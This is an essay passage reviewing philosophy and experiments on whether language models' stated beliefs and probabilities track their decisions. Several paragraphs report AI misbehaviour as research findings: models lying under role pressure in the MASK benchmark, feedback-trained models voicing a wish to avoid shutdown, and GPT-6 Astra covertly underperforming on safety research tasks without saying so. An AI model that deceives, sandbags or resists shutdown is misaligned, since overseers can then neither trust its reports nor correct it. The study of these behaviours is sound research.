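According to the transparency account, we answer "Do I believe p?" by considering whether p is true, not by looking inward. If we conclude that p is true, we say "I believe p". In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans observed that if someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would consider the same facts as if they had asked whether there would be one. Alex Byrne has pointed out that this method can hardly go wrong, because anyone who concludes that p thereby believes it, even if p is false. Fricke thinks Evans's remark is a more promising start than Davidson's argument.

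The method has two weaknesses. It shows the conclusion we reach now, so if we make up our minds while answering, it won't show what we believed before. Our conclusion may also differ from how we generally behave. A manager may sincerely conclude that men and women are equally competent and still check the women's work more often. Davidson held that we can be wrong about our own beliefs because they are dispositions that show themselves in many ways over time.

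Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we learn our own beliefs by interpreting ourselves, with the same ability we use to interpret others. We have more evidence in our own case, including the words we say silently to ourselves, our mental images and our feelings. But none of these is a belief, so we still have to interpret them. Carruthers thinks the process feels direct only because it is quick and we don't notice it. Davidson accepted that we sometimes learn what we believe by interpreting ourselves, and mentioned a little girl who asked how she could know what she thought until she saw what she said, but he denied that this is the normal case.

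### What experiments on people show

If Carruthers is right, misleading evidence should give people false beliefs about their own minds without their noticing. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected results of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one furthest to the right and 12% the one furthest to the left. People mentioned things like the knit when asked for their reasons. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it had made a difference.

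In another study, students memorised pairs of words and were later asked to name a detergent. Those whose lists included "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide". They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. In further experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed what would influence participants, and their guesses largely matched the reasons participants gave. The participants seem to have relied on common ideas about what influences people, much as language models' self-reports seem to draw on a stock description of language models.

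Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the test was unfair. The effect of position appears only when we compare many shoppers, and each shopper saw only her own choice. She may have worked from left to right and found that the last pair felt best. "I liked the knit" would then be true, but would leave out why the knit felt better.

Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of people's judgements, and they accepted that people know a good deal about their current thoughts, feelings and plans. Their results are a reason to distrust answers to "Why did you take the umbrella?", but they don't show that people are wrong about whether they expect rain.

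*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), a later study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, tested reports of opinions. The 160 participants rated how far they agreed with moral statements, such as one on whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. When they turned back to the first page of the survey, a hidden patch of glue had replaced two of the statements with their opposites, while the ratings stayed the same. The experimenters then asked them to read some statements aloud and explain their answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and many gave coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected.

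Carruthers's theory explains the result well, since people saw their own rating on the page and could infer their opinion from it. But they may also have reconsidered the question and found good arguments for the other side, as the transparency account allows. Some may have noticed something odd and trusted the paper over their memory. On any of these explanations, a fluent and sincere defence of an opinion is weak evidence that the speaker held it a few minutes earlier.

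### What carries over to language models

Part of Davidson's argument applies to AI models. If a model uses "rain" consistently in its answers about forecasts, photographs and umbrellas, an interpreter can presume that the model means rain by it. She can interpret the words "I believe" in the same way. If a model used them only when it was about to contradict someone, she should conclude that the phrase is a polite way to disagree, not that the model keeps making mistakes about its own mind.

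But the argument assumes the speaker is sincere, and with a model, whether it is sincere is often the main thing we want to know. Training can also change what a model says about itself. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. Developers could equally train a model to deny having any desires. Either statement might be true, but we couldn't tell from the statement alone, because the training would produce it whether or not it was true.

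Each theory of self-knowledge suggests a different way a model's report could still be accurate. An inner sense would require a mechanism connecting the model's internal states to its reports. Self-interpretation would require only the transcript, which an observer can also read, and researchers have tested whether models have any advantage over such observers. Transparency requires the least, since the model only has to put "I believe" in front of its answer about whether it will rain. The self-report is then exactly as reliable as that answer, and a model with a reason to misstate the forecast has the same reason to misstate its belief.

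One way to test sincerity is to ask a model the same question with and without giving it a reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built *The MASK Benchmark* on this idea. In one of their examples, a model acts as an assistant to the publicity team of the Fyre Festival, which was a fraud, and has to say whether the festival's customers were scammed. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the same facts in neutral terms, several times and in different ways. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If the answer to the publicity team contradicts this belief, they count it as a lie.

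The researchers separately compare the neutral answers with the truth. A model that is wrong about the festival but says the same thing to everyone is therefore inaccurate but honest. Many earlier tests of honesty confused inaccuracy with dishonesty. None of the 30 models gave plainly honest answers in more than 46% of cases, and the other answers included evasions as well as lies. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its false statements had been lies, it usually said they had.

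"Lie" may be too harsh a word when a model's instructions tell it to play a publicity assistant. This objection matters if we want to judge the model, but less if we want to know what it believes, because a statement made in a role is poor evidence of belief whether or not we call it a lie. A more serious problem is that the neutral answers are also the model's own words. If training had taught a model to give the same false answer in every setting, MASK would record the falsehood as its belief.

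Training can also make reports more honest, at least about things that trainers can check. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Trainers can check a report about conduct against a record of what the model did, but they have no such record of its beliefs.

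Sometimes a model gives no report at all. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks described as safety research than on matched tasks described as capabilities research, and that the model didn't disclose this. Comparing the tasks revealed the gap without relying on the model's sincerity, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model believed it was holding back.

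## Testing reported probabilities against decisions

When a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease, the figure measures the model's degree of belief only if the model also acts as if the chance were 30%. Researchers have checked whether models do this in medical decisions, in choices with stated costs, and in bets.

### Why scoring rules work better on people

Economists who want to know someone's degree of belief often pay that person according to a scoring rule, a formula that turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into a payment. A scoring rule is proper if reporting what you believe gives you the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, a person who reports p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.3 has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79 if they report 0.3, compared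 with 0.75 if they report 0.5 and 0.70 if they report 0.

This works on people because we can pay them and assume that they want the money. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to justify any particular assumption about what a language model wants, and hard to offer the model a credible incentive. A prompt can mention a score, but the model receives nothing for it. For this reason, the speaker in Jessica's satire doubts that models would react to a scoring rule in a prompt.

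Yamin and colleagues told models that their reported probabilities would be scored by squared error. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's reports typically changed by 0.07, less than the 0.09 by which they varied when the prompt stayed the same. Reports from Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, changed by 0.22, about twice their usual variation. But Llama may be sensitive to wording, so the change doesn't show that its reports became more honest.

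Developers can also use a scoring rule as a training reward, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), and the reward then changes the model. Trainers need to know the true outcome to do this, because a proper scoring rule takes it as an input, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes. A model can also learn to report accurate probabilities without using them to make decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a quadratic reward for accurate probabilities. Its hail forecasts improved, but its decisions about whether to issue a hail warning, made in separate conversations, agreed with its forecasts 16 percentage points less often than before. On an artificial task with tables of data, agreement rose by about 10 percentage points.

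### A test that doesn't assume what the model wants

Yamin and colleagues ask a model for the probability that a patient is ill, then start a new conversation and ask for a decision about the same patient, so that neither answer can influence the other. The experimenters know the true diagnosis, but the model doesn't. They then test whether a nearly rational agent with some set of values could believe the reported probabilities and still make those decisions.

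To make this precise, they define a class of agents called perturbed utility maximizers. Such an agent has a utility for each combination of action and outcome, such as treating a patient who turns out to be well. It works out the expected utility EU of each action from its degree of belief, and chooses action 1 with probability q₁, action 2 with probability q₂, and so on, so as to maximize

q₁ × EU(1) + q₂ × EU(2) + … − C(q).

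Without C, the agent would always take the best action. C is strictly convex, which means that its value for a blend of two patterns of choice is always lower than the average of its values for the two separately. This usually leads the agent to mix its actions while favouring the better ones. With one common choice of C, an agent with two options takes the better one 73% of the time if the options differ by 1 unit of utility, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. With another, the agent balances expected utility against staying close to a default way of behaving, much as some training methods make a language model do. The agent's utilities must also be such that its beliefs affect which action looks better.

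The utilities may depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the case description. Otherwise every model would pass. If a model treated exactly the men over 50, we could explain its choices by saying that it likes treating men over 50, without mentioning any belief about illness. An observer can't distinguish an agent who likes treating the sort of people who are ill from one who believes that those people are ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore count whatever in the agent's choices predicts illness as part of its beliefs.

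This restriction plays a similar role to Ramsey's assumption that a prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens, and it can also fail. A doctor might treat children at a lower probability of illness than adults, because a child could lose more years of life to a missed illness. Suppose that, among patients to whom the doctor gives the same probability, the children are ill more often. The doctor's decisions would then predict illness better than the doctor's probabilities do, even if the doctor didn't know that the children were ill more often.

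### When decisions contain more than the report

If a reported probability is the belief behind an agent's choices, it should contain everything the agent knows about the outcome and uses to make those choices. Once we know the report, we should learn nothing more from the action about whether the patient is ill. Statisticians would call the report a sufficient statistic. The condition follows from how the agents are defined, because the case description affects their choices only through their degree of belief.

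Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and then makes these decisions:

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not treated | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, since they give each patient a 30% chance of being ill and 30 of the 100 patients are. But half of the treated patients are ill, compared with a sixth of the others. An agent that gave every patient a 30% chance might still treat some and not others, but it would have no way to pick out the ill ones. If it treated 40 patients, we would expect about 12 of them to be ill, and the probability of at least 20 being ill would be less than one in a thousand. The model must have picked up something about the patients, perhaps an abnormal heart tracing, that affected its decisions but not its reports.

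We can measure how much the reports leave out by trying to predict who is ill. If we predict 30% for everyone, the average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If we also use the model's decisions, and predict 50% for the treated patients and 17% for the others, the error falls to 0.18, a reduction of about 13%.

A badly calibrated model can also meet the condition. If it reported 60% for all 100 patients and treated them as someone who believed 60% would, without favouring the ill ones, its decisions would add no information to its reports. The 60% would be wrong, but it could well be what the model believed.

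### Whether choices follow the report

A model that reported random numbers and treated random patients would also meet the sufficiency condition, because its decisions would carry no information about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that the model's choices shift steadily as the reported probability rises. With two options, the share of patients treated should go up if treatment is worth more for ill patients than for well ones.

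In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, the models could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. Deferring may become more common as the probability rises from 10% to 50% and then less common again, so we can't expect the share of every action to only rise or only fall. They give each action a number d, its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is well. The average d of the chosen actions must never fall as the reported probability rises, and it must increase whenever the pattern of choices changes.

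For example, let d be 0 for ruling the illness out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it:

| Reported probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.40 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.75 |

The average rises, so these choices pass, even though deferring rises and then falls. The experimenters don't know a model's real values of d, so they search for any set that works, which makes the test very tolerant. A model whose goal was to misdiagnose everyone could pass, as long as it did so more reliably when it was more confident in the correct diagnosis.

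Yamin and colleagues prove that no further test of this kind is possible. If a model meets both conditions, then some agent in the class, with a slightly looser requirement on C, could hold the reported probabilities and produce the same data. But passing doesn't prove that the model holds them. A model that always reports half of its real degree of belief would also pass, because its reports would contain the same information and put the patients in the same order. Similarly, the farmer's preferences didn't determine her degree of belief in rain.

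### Results from four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues used real data on heart disease from heart tracings and patient records, and real data on diabetes from a US telephone survey. They also used two models of childhood illness built by a specialist, one for fever and one for crying babies who might have colic. In each setting, they gave the language models each of 200 cases five times.

Every model failed the sufficiency condition in every setting. The table shows how much, on average, adding a model's decisions to its reports reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis. In the invented example, this reduction was 13%.

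| Model | Average reduction in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but the discrepancies vary widely between settings. On heart disease, the decisions reduced the error by 16% on average, and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. On fever, the average was 2%. On diabetes, almost all of the discrepancy came from Llama, while the other three models were close to zero. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5's average. Results from only four models, one of them clearly worse than the rest, are weak evidence that reports generally get better as models become more capable.

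The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and setting, choices clearly tracked the reports. In six more, the data were compatible with this but didn't establish it, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition. On crying babies, Llama's choices tracked its reports more consistently than any other model's did, but its decisions still gave a good deal of information that its reports didn't.

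Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues adjusted the reported probabilities to match the true frequencies without changing their order, and in every case the decisions still contained information that the adjusted reports lacked.

They describe an agent that fails the sufficiency condition as knowing more than it says, but an agent could also fail because its reports vary randomly, without holding anything back. The models' reports on a single case typically varied by about 10 percentage points from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model would on average give one patient a probability of 40% and another 20%, but happens to say 30% for both. When it decides in a new conversation, it will still be more likely to treat the first patient. Its decisions would then provide information that its reports lack, even though it was reporting its belief as well as it could.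 An experimenter could reduce this problem by combining many answers about each case into one estimate, as Smolin and Wilder do with their latent belief.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reports obeyed the laws of probability. If half of a group of patients are over 50, and a model reports a probability of 40% for those over 50 and 20% for the rest, it should report 30% for a patient of unknown age. All the models departed from this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. A model can apparently act on its probabilities even when they are inconsistent with each other, as people often do.

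### The point at which a model changes its choice

Sun and colleagues get a definite number from a model's choices by telling the model the penalty for each kind of mistake. They show it a table of past cases with yes-or-no features and outcomes, and ask whether to give a new case the positive label. The penalties for a false positive and a false negative always add up to 10, and a correct answer has no penalty. If a model gives the positive outcome probability p, its expected penalty is (1 − p) × the false-positive penalty if it uses the positive label, and p × the false-negative penalty if it doesn't. It should therefore use the positive label when p is above the false-positive penalty divided by 10.

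Each case comes with nine pairs of costs, so that this threshold runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.35. When a false positive costs 3 and a false negative costs 7, the positive label has an expected cost of 1.95 and the negative label 2.45, so the model should choose the positive label. When the costs are 4 and 6, the expected costs are 2.60 and 2.10, so it should switch to the negative one. An observer who sees the switch can infer that the model's degree of belief is between 0.3 and 0.4, without asking it how likely the outcome is.

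This works only if the model switches once. If a model uses the positive label at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.4, no single degree of belief explains its choices. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning effort switched once in every case, and without reasoning it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning switched once in 71% of cases on the simplest tables and 45% on those with five features.

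When a model switched once, Sun and colleagues compared the belief revealed by its decisions with the probability it reported in a separate conversation. The two were close for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash when these models reasoned first, and further apart for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. The comparison leaves out the most erratic choices, so it probably makes the weaker models look more consistent than they are.

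When a model's choice doesn't match its reported probability, it may have used a different probability or handled the costs badly. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities, without the data, and asked it to choose again. With medium reasoning, its choices matched the probabilities every time, up from 98.4% when it reported and chose in separate conversations. It could clearly use the costs, so the few earlier mismatches probably came from different beliefs in the two conversations. Without reasoning, its choices matched only 88% of the time, about the same as before. It seems to have had trouble applying the costs even when given the probabilities, though it may instead have ignored the probabilities.

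This helps check the experiment's main assumption, that a model adopts the costs in the prompt. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning evidently did. But the task was artificial, and a model might not set aside its own priorities so readily when a prompt describes a real patient.

### Models that ignore the stakes

Other experiments have found models that hardly respond to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer hard questions or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100 points. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least penalty / (penalty + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

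The models kept answering almost every question, whatever the penalty. On a very difficult set of questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, but when the penalty was 10 or more, its decision whether to answer matched its reported confidence only 26% of the time. Explicitly telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the reported confidence themselves, the models' losses shrank considerably. The reports therefore contained useful information that the models did not use in their decisions, the reverse of what Yamin and colleagues found.

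Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have a strong habit of answering, and this seems right. DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with reasoning than without it, so a lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Such a habit would affect Sun and colleagues' task less, because both options there are answers. An observer who inferred degrees of belief from the models' failure to abstain would be measuring this habit, and would wrongly conclude that the models were nearly certain of everything.

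When nobody varies the stakes, reported confidence does predict what models do. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. Kumaran interprets such reports as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. If so, a report of 80% may partly reflect that readiness, and we can't treat it as a pure degree of belief just because the model's behaviour fits it.

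### Betting against one's own forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared models' forecasts with their bets on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers first asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely each event was. Then they gave the models the market's probability and an imaginary $100 to bet.

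The prompt told the models what to maximize, which determines the best bet for any degree of belief. For instance, if the market probability of an event is 45.4% and a model believes the probability is 55.4%, the best bet under one standard rule is $18.30 on "yes". Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin when the market odds were wrong, so they had some grasp of the task.

On the real questions, the models often bet on the wrong side. Someone who thinks an event is more likely than the market does should bet on it, even if they are bad at working out how much to bet. No model bet on the side its own forecast favored more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts in a majority of cases. But the models mostly kept to the same side when Pal and colleagues changed what the models had to maximize, so their bets weren't random.

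The models may have been betting on a fairly stable belief that differed from their forecasts. But the market's probability appeared only in the betting prompt, and a sensible forecaster might revise a forecast on seeing it. Pal and colleagues' published sample prompt also shows an example bet on "yes" but none on "no", which could have nudged the models towards "yes". Sun and colleagues avoid the market problem by giving a model the same evidence when it reports a probability and when it chooses.

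Good calibration didn't guarantee consistent behaviour in Pal and colleagues' study either. Across their experiments, probabilities the models stated in words were much better calibrated than those calculated from the likelihood of a one-letter answer, but they matched the models' actions less well.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between forecasts and actions, and think both are probably partly true. The methods of asking may not accurately capture the confidence a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence and form a new one each time. One report and one bet per question can't distinguish these explanations, because either would produce the same mismatch.

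## Inferring one degree of belief from many answers

We can try to find out whether a model has no fixed degree of belief, or has one that a single question measures badly, by asking it more questions. If a model has one degree of belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, its answers about that patient should all depend on that degree of belief, so an observer who has seen some of the answers should be able to predict the rest.

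Smolin and Wilder turned this idea into a statistical method. They treat every answer, including a stated probability, as a noisy sign of one unobserved number, the latent belief. Psychologists measure ability in a similar way, estimating it from a whole test rather than from the answer to any one question.

### From answers to a number

For each case, such as one patient, the method assumes a number z between 0 and 1. Each yes-or-no decision depends on z through a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1:

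logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β above 0.

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)]. Each question has its own α and β, which together determine a threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely. The value of β also determines how sharply the answers change around that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If β is 2, the language model answers yes 16% of the time when z is 0.1 and 75% of the time when z is 0.3. If β is 10, the model almost never answers yes at 0.1 and almost always does at 0.3.

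A stated probability follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

reported probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

The average of this distribution is z, and a higher φ means that reports cluster more tightly around it. If z is 0.3 and φ is 20, the reports have a standard deviation of 0.1. The language model's reports could be 20% on one occasion and 40% on another with no change in its belief. Answers to questions with five ordered options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", are modelled using similar logistic curves with four cut-offs.

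The method also assumes that the answers are independent of each other once z is fixed. Smolin and Wilder estimate the curves from one set of cases, then use Bayes' rule to infer z from the answers in a new case.

Suppose, for example, that z can only be 0.1 or 0.3, and that both are equally likely at first. The language model answers yes to the question with a threshold of 0.2 and a β of 2. It would do so 75% of the time if z were 0.3 but only 16% of the time if z were 0.1, so the probability that z is 0.3 rises to 82%. It then answers no to a similar question with a threshold of one third, and the probability falls to 73%. The real calculation updates the probability of every possible value of z in the same way, using up to 15 answers.

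### Why the curves must be simple

If we could draw the curves however we liked, a single number could reproduce any set of answers. We could write each yes as 1 and each no as 0, string the answers together as the binary digits of z, and give each question a curve that depends only on its own digit. The curves would fit perfectly, but z would have nothing to do with kidney disease. Kurt's interpreter had the same problem with "It is raining or it is Friday", which made Kurt right every time.

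Smolin and Wilder therefore require every curve to rise steadily with z. This requirement and the assumption of independence correspond to the monotonicity and sufficiency conditions that Yamin and colleagues derived from decision theory. Wilder argues in a blog post that we need some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together, even though no real agent fully meets it. Davidson defended the principle of charity in much the same way.

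Smolin and Wilder tried more flexible rising curves and, separately, added a second latent number for each case. Neither change predicted the answers noticeably better than the simple curves did. The second number might have helped if a model's caution, as well as its confidence, varied from patient to patient. This check would not detect caution that is the same for every patient, because α absorbs any constant tendency.

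### Patients, werewolves and surveys

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three subject areas. In the first, the language model reads a short profile of a real person from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and decides whether to screen him for chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out which of them is a werewolf. The model is shown what one player could see and decides whether to vote out another. In the third, it reads the materials of a survey experiment and predicts which of two groups gave the higher average answer. In one experiment, one group read about a rising stock market and the other about phone networks, and both then said how blue-collar workers had been doing.

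Each case comes with 16 prompts. One asks for a numerical probability, and two ask the model to pick from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 ask for decisions. One of these simply asks what to do, and the remaining 12 specify the stakes in three different ways:

| Act if the probability is at least | A miss costs, compared with a false alarm | A bet wins or loses |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times as much | 2 points or 1 point |
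| 20% | 4 times as much | 4 points or 1 point |
| 10% | 9 times as much | 9 points or 1 point |
| 5% | 19 times as much | 19 points or 1 point |

An agent that maximizes its expected score should answer the three prompts in each row the same way. In the first row, a model with a degree of belief of 0.4 that the patient is ill should screen, because 0.4 is above 33.3%. It should also accept the bet, which is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a miss, the expected loss is 0.6 with screening and 0.8 without it, so again the model should screen. At a degree of belief of 0.3, all three answers change to no. If a model's answers differ within a row, either the wording or chance must have affected them.

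The nine language models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and places it below the flagship Sol, so the study did not cover the strongest models of its time.

### Predicting answers the observer has not seen

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the probability that the prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models had concordances between 0.8 and 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z, but only loosely, whereas the most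 capable models acted almost as if they had a fixed cut-off.

This test lets the observer learn each question's curve from earlier cases. A model could do well in it and still ignore its instructions, for example by always demanding a probability of 50% when told that 20% is enough, because the fitted α would absorb the difference. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a harder test with a single curve for all 12 decisions with stated stakes:

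logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, and α and β are the same for every prompt. They fitted this curve to two of the three framings, or two of the three subject areas, and used it to predict answers in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, even when both the framing and the subject were new. Predictions for weaker models became significantly less accurate.

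These transfer results also help answer the objection that z only summarizes the case. Older people are more likely to have kidney disease, so a model could give answers that fit together well just by recommending more screening and naming higher probabilities for older patients. But an observer who had learned only how a model reacts to age could not predict its votes in Werewolf. To do that, the observer needs to know how likely the model thinks something is and what the stakes are, which is how decision theory says a belief should work.

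### How much one stated probability tells us

Asking 16 questions every time we want to know what a model believes would be slow and expensive. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested how well the numerical probability does by itself. They predicted each of the other 15 answers twice, once from the stated probability alone and once from all the answers except the one they were predicting. They then compared how far each prediction rose above chance:

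share recovered = (concordance from the stated probability − 0.5) / (concordance from all other answers − 0.5).

If all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%. For the best models, the share was over 90%, so one stated probability was nearly as informative about the model's other answers as a whole battery of questions. The stated probability was a significantly worse summary for weak models, whose latent beliefs were also less useful for predicting what they would do.

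This is the best evidence so far that asking a capable model for a probability is a good way to measure its degree of belief. It also suggests that noise in the reports may partly explain why Yamin and colleagues found that decisions contained information missing from a single report. When Smolin and Wilder combined all 16 answers, a highly capable model's decisions added little information about the true outcome, with average violations of the sufficiency condition below 5% in relative terms. But the combined estimate already includes the decision under test, which makes the condition easier to meet.

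### Is the yardstick independent of the report?

The stated probabilities are also used to calculate z, the measure they are compared with. The Beta distribution makes z equal to the average report by definition, so a match between the two isn't evidence that the reports are on the right scale. If a model always reported half of its real degree of belief, z would also be half of the real value.

The share of over 90% depends only partly on this definition, because it measures how well the report puts the other 15 answers in order, and halving every report would not change that order. But the report still helps to fit z, and the larger set of answers it is compared with includes the report itself. A stricter test would estimate z from the decisions alone and then compare it with the reports.

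We can use the thresholds to check the scale. If a model halves its reports but follows its instructions, then when told to screen at 20%, it will start screening when z is only 10%. Smolin and Wilder plotted the estimated thresholds against the instructed ones for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones and hardly differed between framings. Terra might still be halving its reports and also waiting for twice the instructed probability, just as the farmer's preferences fitted two sets of numbers. But the two errors would have to cancel out in all three framings, which seems unlikely.

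The weaker models' thresholds deviated further from the instructions and depended on the framing. These models often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. Badly scaled reports can't explain this difference, because they would shift the thresholds in all three framings alike. The models may have been risk-averse or found bets harder to work out. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. On this view, we can use a weak model's "30%" to infer that it thinks one patient more likely to be ill than another, but we shouldn't use the number in calculations.

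The yardstick also calls for caution because 12 of the 13 decisions state odds, costs or a threshold, and every prompt asks the model to reason before it answers. A capable model can estimate a probability in its written reasoning and compare it with the figure given in the prompt. It is therefore less surprising that a stated probability predicts these decisions than it would be for ordinary advice, where nobody mentions a number. Only one of the 13, the plain question about screening, is closer to ordinary advice.

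These results also do not show that a model can introspect, because all 16 prompts are questions about a patient, a player or an experiment, and none is about the model's own beliefs. As with the forecast of rain, adding "I believe" to an answer would not be evidence that the model had consulted an internal state.

### Where a single number fails

In small models, stated confidence can depend heavily on the form of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters each. The models expressed confidence in their answers as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The three measures barely correlated, at 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers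 and choices. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so the models should have answered whenever they were more than two thirds confident. They gave a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed on more than a quarter of those questions.

These numbers were poor measures of belief, but they concern a model's confidence in its own answers, and they come from models much weaker than the best ones Smolin and Wilder tested. The poor results are a good reason to check a small model before relying on what it says, but not a good reason to distrust Terra.

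If a model has a single latent belief, the stakes should also affect only what it does, not how likely it thinks something is. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of the courses in either semester, and the model has to decide whether to offer academic support. They first asked for the probability that the student would drop out, averaging five answers, and then asked again in a prompt that said how bad each mistake would be. The stated probabilities moved by 10 to 27 percentage points more than random variation would explain, although the evidence about the student was the same.

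When these models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had given in the same response. Reasoning reduced that share to 5–8% for the three most coherent models. Fine-tuning on consistent examples also made the models more coherent, but the examples paired each model's earlier probability with the decision it implied, so coherence after such training is weak evidence about what the model believed before.

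Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions, and a longer task may give a model more opportunities to lose track of information. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who inferred the model's belief from its move would have been wrong. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that actions, too, are a noisy sign of belief.

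### One model or many conversations

A model's reasoning varies from one conversation to the next, so two conversations about the same patient could end in different beliefs. It is therefore unclear who holds the belief we have so far attributed to "the model."

Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per subject area, each model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without having to settle on a number. They then sampled five independent answers about the event's probability from the end of each passage. This gave 25 answers per case, or 750 for each model and subject area.

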